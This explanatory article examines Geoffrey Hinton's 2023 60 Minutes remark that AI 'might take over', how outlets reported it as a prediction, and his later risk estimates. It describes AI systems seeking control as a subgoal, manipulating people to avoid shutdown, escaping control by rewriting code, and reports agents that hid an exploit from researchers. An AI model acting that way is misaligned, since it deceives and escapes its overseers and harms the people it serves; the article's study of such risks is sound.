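# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 remark on AI takeover: what he said and how it was reported

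## What did Hinton say about AI takeover on 60 Minutes?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research helped make today's artificial intelligence possible. He spent decades working on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by strengthening the connections that lead to right answers and weakening those that lead to wrong ones. Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with John Hopfield.

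In May 2023, at 75, Hinton left Google after ten years there. Age was one reason, according to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). By then he thought that AI would become more intelligent than people. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him as having "suddenly switched" his views on this.

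Five months later, on 8 October 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast correspondent Scott Pelley's 13-minute interview with Hinton. CBS put the video online as *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly* (2023). Hinton called a takeover "a possibility" and added "I'm not saying it will happen", but some coverage reported this as a forecast.

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. It need not involve extinction, which Hinton did not mention in the exchange. He said that a takeover could happen, but did not estimate how likely it was (say, 10%) or predict that it would happen.

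### Which text to trust

The CBS transcript now online, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023), is from the network's 2024 update. In it, Pelley says Hinton is 76 and refers to what CBS "first reported last year". Hinton's age is 75 in the original, as the subtitles to 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton* show.

The update did not change the remark. Stephen Downes's *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* reproduces much of the transcript from before the update, and its takeover exchange matches the current CBS text word for word. Downes copied the transcript from an earlier column by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had inserted his own replies as if he were a third person in the studio, and Downes then added more. The introduction has hardly changed either. A copy dated 17 October 2023, Pelley's *"Godfather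 of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise*, already includes the line that "there's a chance the machines could take over".

Even an accurate transcript of the broadcast includes only what CBS chose to air. CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, an article on the same interview, quotes Hinton recommending "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread", and neither phrase is in the broadcast. Since CBS cut some of the interview, two consecutive sentences in the broadcast may have been further apart in the original conversation.

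### The exchange, turn by turn

Takeover came up near the end of the interview, after Pelley asked what path forward would ensure safety. Hinton said that he didn't know, and that he could not see "a path that guarantees safety". He explained that people usually get new things wrong the first time, and that with AI "we can't afford to get it wrong".

Pelley asked why not. "Well, because they might take over," Hinton said.

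That is the first mention of takeover in the conversation itself. Hinton raises it as a reason for care, to explain why a first mistake with AI could be worse than a first mistake with something else. His explanation works even if a takeover is fairly unlikely, since a modest chance of permanently losing control would be reason enough to worry about mistakes. The word "might" limits how strongly he makes the claim.

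To check that he had understood, Pelley asked, "Take over from humanity?" Hinton said yes, and added, "That's a possibility." He was confirming what he meant by taking over, and saying that it could happen. Quoting only the "yes" would make his answer sound close to a forecast, but he gave no date or likelihood.

Pelley then asked, "Why would they want to?" Hinton began his now-famous reply, "I'm not saying it will happen." He went on, "If we could stop them ever wanting to, that would be great ..." Short versions of the quotation tend to leave out at least the last sentence.

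If the quotation ends at "great", Hinton's reply is almost reassuring, because he isn't predicting a takeover and there is a remedy that everyone would welcome. But in the last sentence he says that he doesn't know whether anyone can remove the thing that would cause a takeover, so the remedy may not exist. This doubt was deliberate. In The New Yorker's podcast episode *Geoffrey Hinton: It's Far Too Late to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, he again said that he did not know what to do, and hoped that "smart young people" would ask whether it is possible to prevent AI "from ever wanting to take over".

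Hinton's "I'm not saying it will happen" is compatible with any likelihood short of certainty, including a high one. It is also easy to mishear as "it won't happen", as Downes seems to have done. His interjection at this point begins "I don't think it will happen either", which implies that Hinton had said it wouldn't, though he hadn't.

The word "it" in Hinton's reply could refer to the takeover or to the wanting, which Pelley had just asked about. The mention of a "possibility" a moment earlier favours the first reading, but the next sentence, about stopping them "ever wanting to", favours the second. Readers of the CBS News article would not notice the ambiguity, because the article leaves out Pelley's question and prints all three sentences of the reply after a line saying that AI has the potential to take over.

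Hinton does not predict a takeover on either reading. In this exchange, AI systems would take over because they wanted to, so if he is not saying they will want control, he is not saying they will take it. But if "it" refers to the wanting, he leaves open what would happen once a system did want control. He sounded much surer about what such systems could do than about what they would want. When Pelley asked several minutes earlier about simply switching off systems that turned malevolent, Hinton answered that they would be able to manipulate people, having learned from every novel ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli".

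### Why would they want to?

Pelley asked for a motive, but Hinton gave only a disclaimer, a wish and a doubt. He may have answered the question in a part of the interview that CBS did not use. He has answered it elsewhere, before and since, and his answer is less mysterious than the word "want" suggests.

The argument rests on subgoals, which are intermediate aims that a system takes on because they help with the goal it already has. Someone who wants to catch a flight, for example, first has to get to the airport. Some subgoals, such as having more control over one's surroundings and staying switched on, help with almost any goal. So a system might try to gain control, or resist losing it, without malice and without anyone having asked it to. It needs only a goal, some freedom to work out the steps, and enough ability to notice that control would help.

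Hinton gave a version of this in May 2023, five months before the broadcast. When the BBC asked what he meant by "bad actors", he described "a kind of worst-case scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin decided to let robots create their own sub-goals, and the robots might eventually arrive at "I need to get more power". In this version, the danger starts with a person's decision. Later that month he told Allyn (2023), on NPR, that systems smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control". That remark doesn't mention a human culprit, though "bad motives" makes the idea sound more like wickedness than the subgoal argument requires.

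Hinton gave his fullest statement much later, in a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, which Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He imagined an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to make the world better to live in, and that removing them was probably not the idea.

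Hinton said that if a system's main concern is human well-being, making it more intelligent may make people safer. But at present, he said, "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." He added that a system much smarter than people would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done", and that this could happen without a bad actor. A takeover requires a system to take control from people, but not to get rid of them.

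This argument explains how a system could come to seek control, which is what Pelley wanted to know. It doesn't show how often that would happen or whether training could prevent it, so on its own it supports only the claim that a system could do so. Ma reports that Hinton later cited a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents instructed to exploit a software flaw worked together and hid what they had done from the researchers. Hinton had no such case to cite when Pelley interviewed him.

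### How firm were his other statements?

Hinton hedged some of his answers in the interview but gave others without qualification. The table sorts his main answers, with the wording from the CBS transcript.

| Subject | Hinton's answer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI systems understand and are intelligent | "Yes", to each question | Flat |
| Whether they will become self-aware | "Oh, yes", then "I think they will, in time" | Flat, with no date |
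| Whether humans will be second in intelligence | "Yeah" | Flat |
| Manipulation | They "will be able to manipulate people" | Flat |
| Drug design | AI is "gonna be very good" at it | Flat |
| Reasoning in five years' time | It "may well be able to reason better than us" | Hedged, leaning towards yes |
| Whether AI learns better than the human mind | "I think they may be, yes" | Hedged |
| Escape from control by rewriting their own code | One of the ways they "might" do it | Hedged |
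| Takeover | They "might"; "a possibility" | Hedged, with no likelihood |
| What happens next | "We just don't know" | Professed ignorance |

In the broadcast, Hinton made firm forecasts about the future of AI, several of them startling, but he was not confident about whether AI would take over.

Most of Hinton's flat answers are a word or two of assent to a sentence Pelley had composed. Pelley suggested that humans would be "the second most intelligent beings on the planet", and Hinton said "Yeah". Moments earlier, Hinton had put the same idea more gently in his own words: "we may have things more intelligent than us". His May interviews suggest that the firmer version is his real view, but the broadcast alone isn't enough to tell. On takeover, Pelley again offered a blunt phrase, but this time Hinton agreed to its meaning and then added a hedge.

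"May well" is stronger than "might". It suggests that Hinton thought AI was quite likely to reason better than humans within five years, so that answer is closer to a probability estimate than anything he said about takeover.

Hinton's critics in 2023 made much the same distinction between his unqualified claims and his hedged one. In the replies that Downes reproduces, Marcus flatly disagrees that current systems understand or are intelligent, and answers the forecast of self-awareness with "How much time? What kinds of systems?" He objects less to the takeover remark. He says that he worries far more about people misusing AI than about machines wanting control, but grants that nobody can "fully rule it out". A sceptic can accept that something is possible much more easily than that it will happen, and Marcus, who said he had been arguing with Hinton for thirty years, could accept that takeover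 was possible.

Hinton never predicted on air that AI would take over, though a viewer could infer it from his claims that AI will outthink people, that it will be able to manipulate them, and that nobody can guarantee safety. That inference also depends on whether the systems will want control, which he said was unclear.

At the end, Hinton told Pelley that his "main message" was that "there's enormous uncertainty about what's gonna happen next". He had already said that nobody fully understands how neural networks do what they do, since people design the learning method but not the network it produces. Immediately after the remark about uncertainty, however, he said without hedging, "These things do understand", and he gave this as the reason to think hard about what comes next.

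## Did the coverage turn a possibility into a prediction?

Some of the coverage did, but rarely in the headlines. Most October 2023 headlines about the interview either left out takeover or said that it "could" or "might" happen. The clearest misreport came from the Daily Mail, which opened an article by saying that Hinton "believes it will ultimately destroy humanity". Other outlets still described takeover as a possibility, but added a date or condition that Hinton had not given, or dropped a word from a nearby quotation.

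### Coverage that kept the possibility

CBS's own article stayed closest to the interview. It prints Hinton's hedge in full. He had also said that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us", and the article reports that he thinks there is "a good chance" of this, which means about the same thing.

Fox News chose a more alarming headline, in which "Terminator" technology "could" take over. Hinton did not mention the film on air. But "could" matches the uncertainty he expressed, and Fox printed his whole reply, starting with "I'm not saying it will happen". Fox also asked outsiders for comment. Christopher Alexander of Pioneer Development Group noted that Hinton wasn't saying AI would "rule humanity". The economist Samuel Hammond thought new research into the inner workings of AI systems suggested the risk of takeover "may be overblown". Anyone who read past the headline would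 probably not have taken the article as a prediction of takeover.

Fox was less careful with Hinton's claim about AI reasoning. It reports that Hammond "agreed" AI will reason better than humans within five years, as if Hinton had said "will", though earlier in the same article it quotes Hinton as saying "may well".

*Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*, which the University of Toronto's U of T News published on 11 October, doesn't mention takeover. It refers to an "existential threat" and quotes Hinton's "main message" of "enormous uncertainty". The headline is still firmer than Hinton's own words, which were "It may be we look back" and see "a kind of turning point". A university has little reason to frighten people about its own professor's work, so the omission of "may be" looks like ordinary shortening.

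### What the headlines claimed

Five headlines mention takeover itself, and all five present it as something that could happen. One is Fox's. The title of CBS's online video uses "might take over", and DailyAI's headline is *The ‘Godfather of AI’ fears AI could take over humanity* (2023). BGR's *‘Godfather of AI’ says that AI could take over* (2023) continues "if humans aren't careful". The fifth headline ends "could one day take over humanity" and appears on Lifeboat Foundation's *Godfather of AI tells ‘60 Minutes’ he fears the technology*, which reprints the start of a news article.

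Several other headlines contain no forecast. Tech Newsday's *Hinton reveals complex realities of AI* (2023) is neutral, and gHacks' *Frightening revelations from Godfather of AI* is alarming but not specific. Benzinga's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Calls For Decision To Protect Humanity* (2023) presents him as calling for a decision, but he had only wondered whether people would look back on this period as the time when they had to make one.

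The Indian site BOOM left the "might" out of its headline, *‘Godfather of AI’, Geoffrey Hinton Warns Of AI Escaping Human Control*, though the article keeps his "might escape control". The headline isn't wrong, because people warn of unlikely things as well as certain ones, but it doesn't show how strongly he put the point.

Two headlines use "will", but about claims other than takeover. Fortune's headline for Hogg's *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (2023) also uses "predicts". That word is fair here because Hinton said flatly in the interview that AI systems "will be able to manipulate people", but it would not be fair if applied to takeover. Hogg's first sentence, in which AI "could learn to manipulate them", is weaker than what Hinton said.

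The Daily Mail's headline was less excusable. In Wombatech's copy of the article, *Geoffrey Hinton, dubbed the 'Godfather of AI,' warns technology will be smarter*, the headline says technology will be smarter "than humans in five years". Hinton had said "may well", not "will", and he was talking about reasoning, which is narrower than being smarter. The article quotes his words further down.

The strongest headline is from an undated retelling, Tarmac Life's *AI Godfather's Terrifying Warning*, which continues "We've Built Our Successors and Can't Turn Them Off". It goes beyond predicting a loss of control and presents it as having already happened, whereas Hinton was talking about what future systems would be able to do if someone tried to switch them off. Tarmac Life also puts "They Will Be More Intelligent Than Us" in quotation marks as a subheading, though Hinton never said it in the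 broadcast. The article ends with his "they might take over" but omits "I'm not saying it will happen".

None of these 14 headlines, counting CBS's article and video separately, states outright that AI will take over. All 14 are in English, and they are too few to show how often the press as a whole misreported the remark, but they are evidence against the idea that headline writers routinely turned it into a forecast. The Daily Mail and BGR articles come closest to forecasting a takeover, but they do so in the body text.

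The table compares nine of the pieces with the CBS News transcript.

| Outlet and date in 2023 | Headline | Claim in the text | Hinton's words | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News article, October | "The risks and promise of artificial intelligence" | AI "has the potential to one day take over" | "That's a possibility" | Nothing of substance |
| University of Toronto, 11 October | "Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI" | "Enormous uncertainty"; nothing on takeover | "It may be we look back" and see one | Headline lost "may be" |
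| Fox News, October | "Terminator" technology "could" take over | Takeover is one of the dangers that could follow; full hedge | "I'm not saying it will happen" | Takeover claim intact; lost "may" from another quotation |
| Benzinga, October | He "Calls For Decision To Protect Humanity" | AI "could have the potential to take over" | "I'm not saying it will happen" | Cut this sentence from his reply |
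| 60 Minutes video, 8 October | AI "might take over" if "it isn't developed responsibly" | "No guaranteed path to safety" | "I can't see a path that guarantees safety" | Title gained a condition |
| DailyAI, 10 October | He "fears AI could take over humanity" | AI "could soon take over" | "They might take over" | Text gained "soon"; lost "may" from another quotation |
| Hogg in Fortune, 10 October | "Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'" | AI "could learn to manipulate them" | "They will be able to manipulate people" | Headline blurred a condition; text weakened the claim |
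| BGR, 11 October | AI "could take over if humans aren't careful" | Takeover "in just five years"; "only a matter of time" | In five years AI "may well be able to reason better" | Moved a date; made a possibility certain |
| Daily Mail, in the Wombatech copy, October | AI "will be smarter than humans in five years" | AI "will ultimately destroy humanity" | "They might take over" | Made a possibility certain; turned takeover into destruction |

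### How the claims changed

The Daily Mail's opening sentence presents a possibility as a certainty. It also replaces takeover with the destruction of humanity, which Hinton did not mention in the exchange. The public statement he signed in May 2023, which Hogg quotes, doesn't justify the Mail's wording. The Mail doesn't cite that statement, which is about "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" and doesn't predict that extinction will happen.

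Readers of the Mail could not have checked the claim either, because the article never quotes the exchange about takeover. Further down, the article says more softly that carrying on with AI "could mean destruction". It also makes Hinton's doubts about safety sound more definite. Hinton said he could not see a path that guarantees safety, but the Mail reported that he "noted that there is no real way to stop" the events he foresees.

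A claim doesn't always get stronger when it is retold. gHacks probably worked from the Mail's article, since both follow the five-year forecast with the same list of "killer robots", fake news and unemployment, and nobody in the broadcast used the phrase "killer robots". But gHacks wrote only that AI systems were "possibly even posing threats to humanity", and it used thephrase "dire prediction" about AI exceeding human abilities.

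Josh Hawkins wrote in BGR that AI "could escape human control and take over in just five years", but Hinton's five-year figure was for AI reasoning better than people, not for takeover. Better reasoning would presumably make it easier for AI to take control from people, which may explain the mistake, but AI would also have to want control, and Hinton was unsure about that. DailyAI made the same mistake more vaguely by writing "soon".

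Hawkins went further, writing that it was "only a matter of time until the AI takes over", then adding, "at least, that seems to be Hinton's message here". This is more honest than the Mail's sentence because Hawkins tells readers that he is interpreting. But Hinton had said on air that his main message was uncertainty.

Pelley asked what to do if the systems became "malevolent", and Hinton was answering that hypothetical. Fortune's headline reduces the condition to the adjective "rogue". Some people will read "Rogue AI will learn" as a claim about any AI that goes rogue, and others as news that rogue AI is coming. The article's text is clearer, saying that AI systems "might" modify their own code, in a sense going rogue, and that if they do, Hinton thinks they will have a way to stop people switching them off. Near the end, Hogg also reports Hinton's doubt about whether anyone can stop such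 systems wanting control, which many short versions leave out.

In the title of its 60 Minutes video, CBS wrote that AI might take over "if it isn't developed responsibly". This added condition suggests that responsible development would prevent a takeover. The title has some basis, since Hinton did say that "we can't afford to get it wrong", but even careful people can make the first-time mistakes he was worried about. CBS's description of the video also undercuts the title by starting with the point that there is "no guaranteed path to safety".

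BGR's "if humans aren't careful" and DailyAI's "if we don't take proper precautions" add much the same condition to Hinton's remark. The error is easy to miss because it makes him sound more reassuring than he was, and people who check AI coverage for mistakes are usually looking for hype.

Benzinga reported that an AI takeover was possible but left out Hinton's explicit refusal to predict one. It seems to have worked from CBS's article, which interrupts Hinton's reply with "he said" after the first sentence. Benzinga's quotation starts just after that interruption, at "If we could stop them". Its introduction to the quotation says AI "could have the potential to take over", which is too cautious to be mistaken for a forecast.

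DailyAI, by contrast, prints the disclaimer but joins two of Hinton's answers into one, so that he seems to say "Yes, that's a possibility. I'm not saying it will happen." In this version, someone asks him whether AI would take over, and Pelley's actual question before the disclaimer, about why AI systems would want to, is missing. The "it" in the disclaimer was ambiguous in the interview, but here it can only mean the takeover.

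### The missing "may"

Fox and DailyAI also dropped a word from a quotation. Both have Hinton describing the start of a period in which "we have things more intelligent than us", but he said "we may have". The "may" is in the transcript, in CBS's article and in the subtitles to the original 60 Minutes broadcast. Without it, Hinton appears to announce that AI more intelligent than people is arriving. Readers are less likely to notice this change than a loose paraphrase, because they expect quotations to be exact.

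The two outlets probably got the error from the same place. Fox credits Yahoo News for the first quotation in its article, about reasoning in five years' time. The Lifeboat Foundation page probably reproduces the start of that Yahoo article, since it calls neural networks "the framework for AI", an unusual phrase that Fox also uses for Hinton's work. But the page doesn't name Yahoo, and its extract ends before any quotation from the interview, so we can't tell from it whether Yahoo dropped the "may".

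Smaller misquotations also suggest a shared source. Hinton said people need to think hard about "what's going to happen next", but Fox, DailyAI and the Daily Mail have "what's next". He said researchers have "a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing", and Fox, DailyAI and Tech Newsday all omit the first "of". The Mail, BGR, DailyAI and BOOM omit "in which" from "one of the ways in which these systems might escape control". Fox and the Mail have "never done before" where he said "never dealt with before".

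Six outlets are unlikely to have made so many identical slips independently. Some probably copied one another, or an article whose writer had transcribed the broadcast by ear. If that article also had "we have" instead of "we may have", a single typing error would explain both misquotations.

### Did anyone correct the errors?

None of the articles shows a correction. Fortune's headline was unchanged in June 2026. A later copy of the BGR article, *'Godfather Of AI' Says That AI Could Take Over*, still describes AI taking over "in just five years".

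The Wombatech copy of the Daily Mail article dates from about April 2025, since its sidebar includes a news item on King Charles's speech to the Italian parliament. The article had been online for 18 months by then, and its opening sentence still described Hinton as believing that AI "will ultimately destroy humanity".

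## Has Hinton become more certain since 2023?

Hinton has not become more certain that AI will take over. Since mid-2024 he has generally put the risk at 10–20%, which he calls a guess. He was already sure in 2023 that AI would become more intelligent than people, but he now expects this sooner, and his warnings have become more urgent.

### "Not inconceivable"

In March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton left Google, Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked him what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity". Silva-Braga wanted a number, but told Hinton he could laugh the question off. "It's somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent," Hinton said, laughing. He added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He said that if people were sensible, they would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe them out, but he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to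 be sensible".

News articles repeated "not inconceivable", often without the context. On its own, the phrase sounds like an understatement from someone who thinks the danger is considerable. In the interview, Hinton used it to avoid giving a number. It means only that something can be imagined, which is about the weakest claim of possibility anyone can make. But it doesn't show that he thought the risk was small, and he may have had a figure in mind that he didn't want to share.

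He was still avoiding giving a probability on 1 May, the day his departure from Google became news. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, the interviewer asks how likely it is that AI could wipe out billions of people. "I don't want to give a number," Hinton replies. When pressed, he gives what he calls a "very sloppy" summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, which is that anyone who faces two alternatives and understands very little of what is going on "should say 50 percent".

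Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference. It gives 50% for any yes-or-no question a person knows nothing about, so the figure reflects ignorance rather than evidence. The figure also depends on how the person divides up the alternatives. With three possible futures (AI kills everyone, AI takes control but leaves people alive, or neither), the same rule gives extinction only 33%. Anyone who reported that Hinton put the risk at 50% in May 2023 would be quoting a number he gave but misrepresenting what he meant by it.

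On 60 Minutes that October he gave no number at all.

### Where the 10–20% came from

In a question-and-answer session posted in June 2024 by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Hinton said of "the existential threat", "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He added that he didn't usually say this because other people thought the risk was lower. He said a plausible figure, taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know", was "sort of 10 to 20%".

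So reports that his own estimate is higher are correct, but some give only half of his answer. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the "more than 50 percent" remark as his personal estimate and leaves out the 10–20%. A reader who sees only that remark might conclude that he privately believes one thing and tells the public another.

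Hinton's 10–20% is an estimate he reached after taking other people's views into account, and he was open about this. Many forecasters keep such an estimate separate from their own first impression, because when well-informed people disagree, each has some reason to think the others have noticed something. Since the range partly reflects what his colleagues think, his private view could have risen or fallen since 2024 without changing the range.

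Hinton repeated the range to a much larger audience in late December 2024, on BBC Radio 4's Today programme. Conley, of the news site Common Dreams, reported that Hinton saw a "10% to 20%" chance that AI could lead to human extinction within three decades, and said that Hinton thought the chances were growing, since his earlier figure had been 10%. But Hinton had already given METR the same range six months earlier, so any increase was not new.

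### "A wild guess"

Hinton spoke to CBS again in April 2025, about AI takeover. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quotes him as saying that the probability of AI systems taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". That range is barely narrower than the one he had joked about two years before. He then said he agreed with Elon Musk that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", and called this a "wild guess".

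TechSpot included Hinton's phrase "wild guess" when it quoted him. Fox 5 NY's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025) left it out and reported that he "projects" a 10% to 20% risk, which makes the figure sound like the result of a calculation. Hinton gave the same range for takeover on CNN in December 2025, according to Sozai's machine-made transcript, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*.

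He was more explicit about how weak such numbers are in August 2026. According to the CNN (2026) transcript, the presenter, Phil Mattingly, quoted him as giving a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI "will wipe out humanity", and asked whether anything had made him pull back. Hinton answered that anybody who estimates probabilities like that "is really just making a wild guess". He said there was no good evidence to base a number on because "it's all so new".

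He also said he had become "a little less scared" over the past year or so because of the idea that people might be able to build AI systems that care more about humans than about themselves. Mattingly had opened by asking about recent cases of AI agents from three companies hacking into other organisations' systems, which gave Hinton an easy opportunity to say that his fears were coming true. He called the agents' behaviour "scary" but partly blamed the companies for being "sloppy".

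On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton about a claim from researchers at the AI company Anthropic that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." He also said that an estimate of only 1% would be silly, according to a Chinese account of the interview, iFeng's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He apparently thinks people can rule out some very low estimates even though they can't work out the right one.

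The News International made Hinton's answer firmer in its own text, reporting that he told the BBC there was "over a 10% probability" of extinction within ten years. The "over" came from the question. Hinton was calling someone else's figure reasonable, and he left out the "over".

The table gives his main estimates up to that point.

| Date | Interview | Outcome | Time span | Number | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
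| March 2023 | CBS | AI wiping out humanity | None | Declined to give one | "Not inconceivable" |
| May 2023 | The Spectator | AI wiping out billions of people | None | 50%, as a rule for when one knows very little | "I don't want to give a number" |
| October 2023 | 60 Minutes | Takeover | None | None | "I'm not saying it will happen" |
| June 2024 | METR | "The existential threat" | None | Over 50% on his own view; 10–20% allowing for others' | "Sort of" |
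| December 2024 | BBC Today | Extinction, as Conley reports it | 30 years | 10–20% | AI "could" lead to it |
| April 2025 | CBS | Takeover | None | 10–20% | "Wild guess" |
| August 2026 | CNN | Extinction, in the presenter's words | None | 10–20%, quoted by the presenter | "Wild guess", "gut feeling" |
| September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | Extinction | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | "Nobody really knows" |

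### One number for three outcomes

The 10–20% figure was the chance that AI would take control in April 2025, and the chance that it would wipe out humanity on CNN in August 2026. A month later, *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's criticism of such forecasts, gave it as the chance of societal collapse. The article linked the figure to the CNN interview, where neither Mattingly nor Hinton had mentioned societal collapse, but it did tell readers that Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess".

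Reports can link even a single answer to different outcomes. Conley reported that Hinton had told the Today programme about extinction, but Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI* attached the 10–20% to "catastrophic consequences for humanity", a phrase that could cover all three outcomes. Hinton is partly responsible for the confusion, because he told METR about "the existential threat" without saying what that included, and he didn't correct Mattingly.

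The three outcomes overlap, but any of them could happen without the others. AI systems could take control and leave people alive. Somebody could use AI to design a virus that killed everyone, without any AI system taking control. And cyberattacks could bring down a society whose survivors later rebuilt it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 15% and that one takeover in three would kill everybody. The chance of extinction through takeover would then be 5%. If extinction could happen no other way, both chances would be 15% only if every takeover killed everybody.

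Hinton doesn't seem to believe that an AI takeover would mean human extinction. On CNN he described two ways for people to survive alongside AI much smarter than themselves. One was to keep power over it, which he thought would be very difficult. The other was to make it care about them, which could work even if they had lost power. Reporting his takeover estimate as an extinction estimate therefore leaves out this second possibility, which had made him less scared.

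### Sooner, or more likely?

On Newsnight, Hinton also said that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or even less. iFeng presents these as estimates of when the catastrophe might happen. But *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025), a CNN Business article from a year earlier, reports that 30 to 50 years was how long he once expected to wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. By 2025 he thought a "reasonable bet" for AGI was "sometime between five and 20 years".

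The arrival of AGI and a takeover are different events. AGI may come first by many years, and a takeover may never follow.

His AGI timeline has not shortened steadily, either. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less, and he wouldn't completely rule out five. In April 2025, Nolan reported him as saying that AGI could arrive in ten years or less. In an August 2025 interview, he gave an estimate close to the one he had given CBS, so much of the change had happened before his warnings became famous.

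The same percentage can be more alarming over a shorter time span. If a 10–20% risk over 30 years were spread evenly, each decade would carry a risk of about 3.5% to 7%. On Newsnight, Hinton found 10% reasonable for a single decade, and at that rate the risk over three decades would be about 27%. Read this way, his Newsnight answer implies a higher risk than his Today answer, even though 10% is the bottom of his usual range.

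But the risk may not be spread evenly over time. If most of the danger comes when AI first becomes much smarter than people, an earlier arrival brings the danger forward without increasing it overall. Hinton could consistently believe that a takeover would come sooner than he used to think and that it is no more likely. His Newsnight answers don't show whether he believes this, and since he says that nobody can estimate these things, he probably didn't have a year-by-year calculation in mind.

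In the autumn of 2026, Hinton gave two even shorter time spans, but they were for preparing for AI, not for a takeover. He said in an interview that people have "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they are creating, as quoted in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). In a podcast from the same month, he said there might be only a year or two left to prepare regulation and safety measures, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

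The other was for an accident. In *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, Booth (2026) reports Hinton's warning that AI could cause a major incident in 2026 or 2027, perhaps by temporarily knocking out power grids or financial systems. Such an outage would be very different from a permanent loss of control.

### What he said in November 2026

That month Hinton spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that he said superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to make sure it stayed under control. He gave no date for a takeover, but the other speaker, former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

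Field attributes both remarks to Christiano, but people who read only the headline, in which the Hinton Lectures ring "a three-year alarm bell", could easily think the three-year figure is Hinton's. Christiano's estimate is much more alarming than anything Hinton has said about timing, though it is also a statement about risk and not a prediction that a takeover will happen.

Later in the month, Channel 4 News published an interview in which its reporter asked Hinton whether there was a chance that AI could exterminate mankind. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quotes him as replying, "I think there is a significant chance of that." He added that there were still "a lot of things we could do to prevent that happening". In May 2023 he had told The Spectator almost the same thing about AI wiping out humanity: "Now I think there's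 a significant chance of that."

Kennedy uses "Could easily get rid of us" as a subheading. In the full answer, Hinton says a superintelligent AI would have many ways to get rid of people "if it wanted to", or if it saw them as an obstacle. As in 2023, he is more certain of what such a system could do than of what it would want.

### Has he ever said that it will happen?

Hinton uses "will" about AI taking control, but usually in a conditional claim. At a conference in May 2023, he said that if people let AI take over, "it will be bad for all of us", MIT Sloan reported. On CNN in August 2026, he said that much smarter systems "will escape control", but he meant that this was likely if companies tried to keep them as obedient assistants, and he recommended that they try something else.

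The closest Hinton comes to an unconditional prediction is a fragment from 2024, "they will take control and make us irrelevant". It appears in *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, a list of references for a video. The list cites a post on X and omits the start of the sentence, which may have contained an "if". If it didn't, the remark would contradict the estimates he gave METR and the BBC that year, because even "more than 50%" means a takeover might not happen.

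## Does it matter whether a warning is reported as a prediction?

On 23 September 2026 the New York Times published a podcast in which Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of destroying society. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said, as Constantin reports. "Enough predictions." Huang added that the 10% was "not grounded on science" and, according to Scribner, that "those predictions are hurtful".

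Hinton replied in an interview with the Guardian on 13 October. Constantin reports that he said he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. He said that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

Huang had accused Hinton of getting predictions wrong and of giving a number with no scientific basis. Hinton can answer the first charge by pointing out that 10% is a probability estimate, not a claim that the event will happen. This doesn't answer the second charge, most of which he had conceded in August, when he told CNN that such numbers were a "wild guess".

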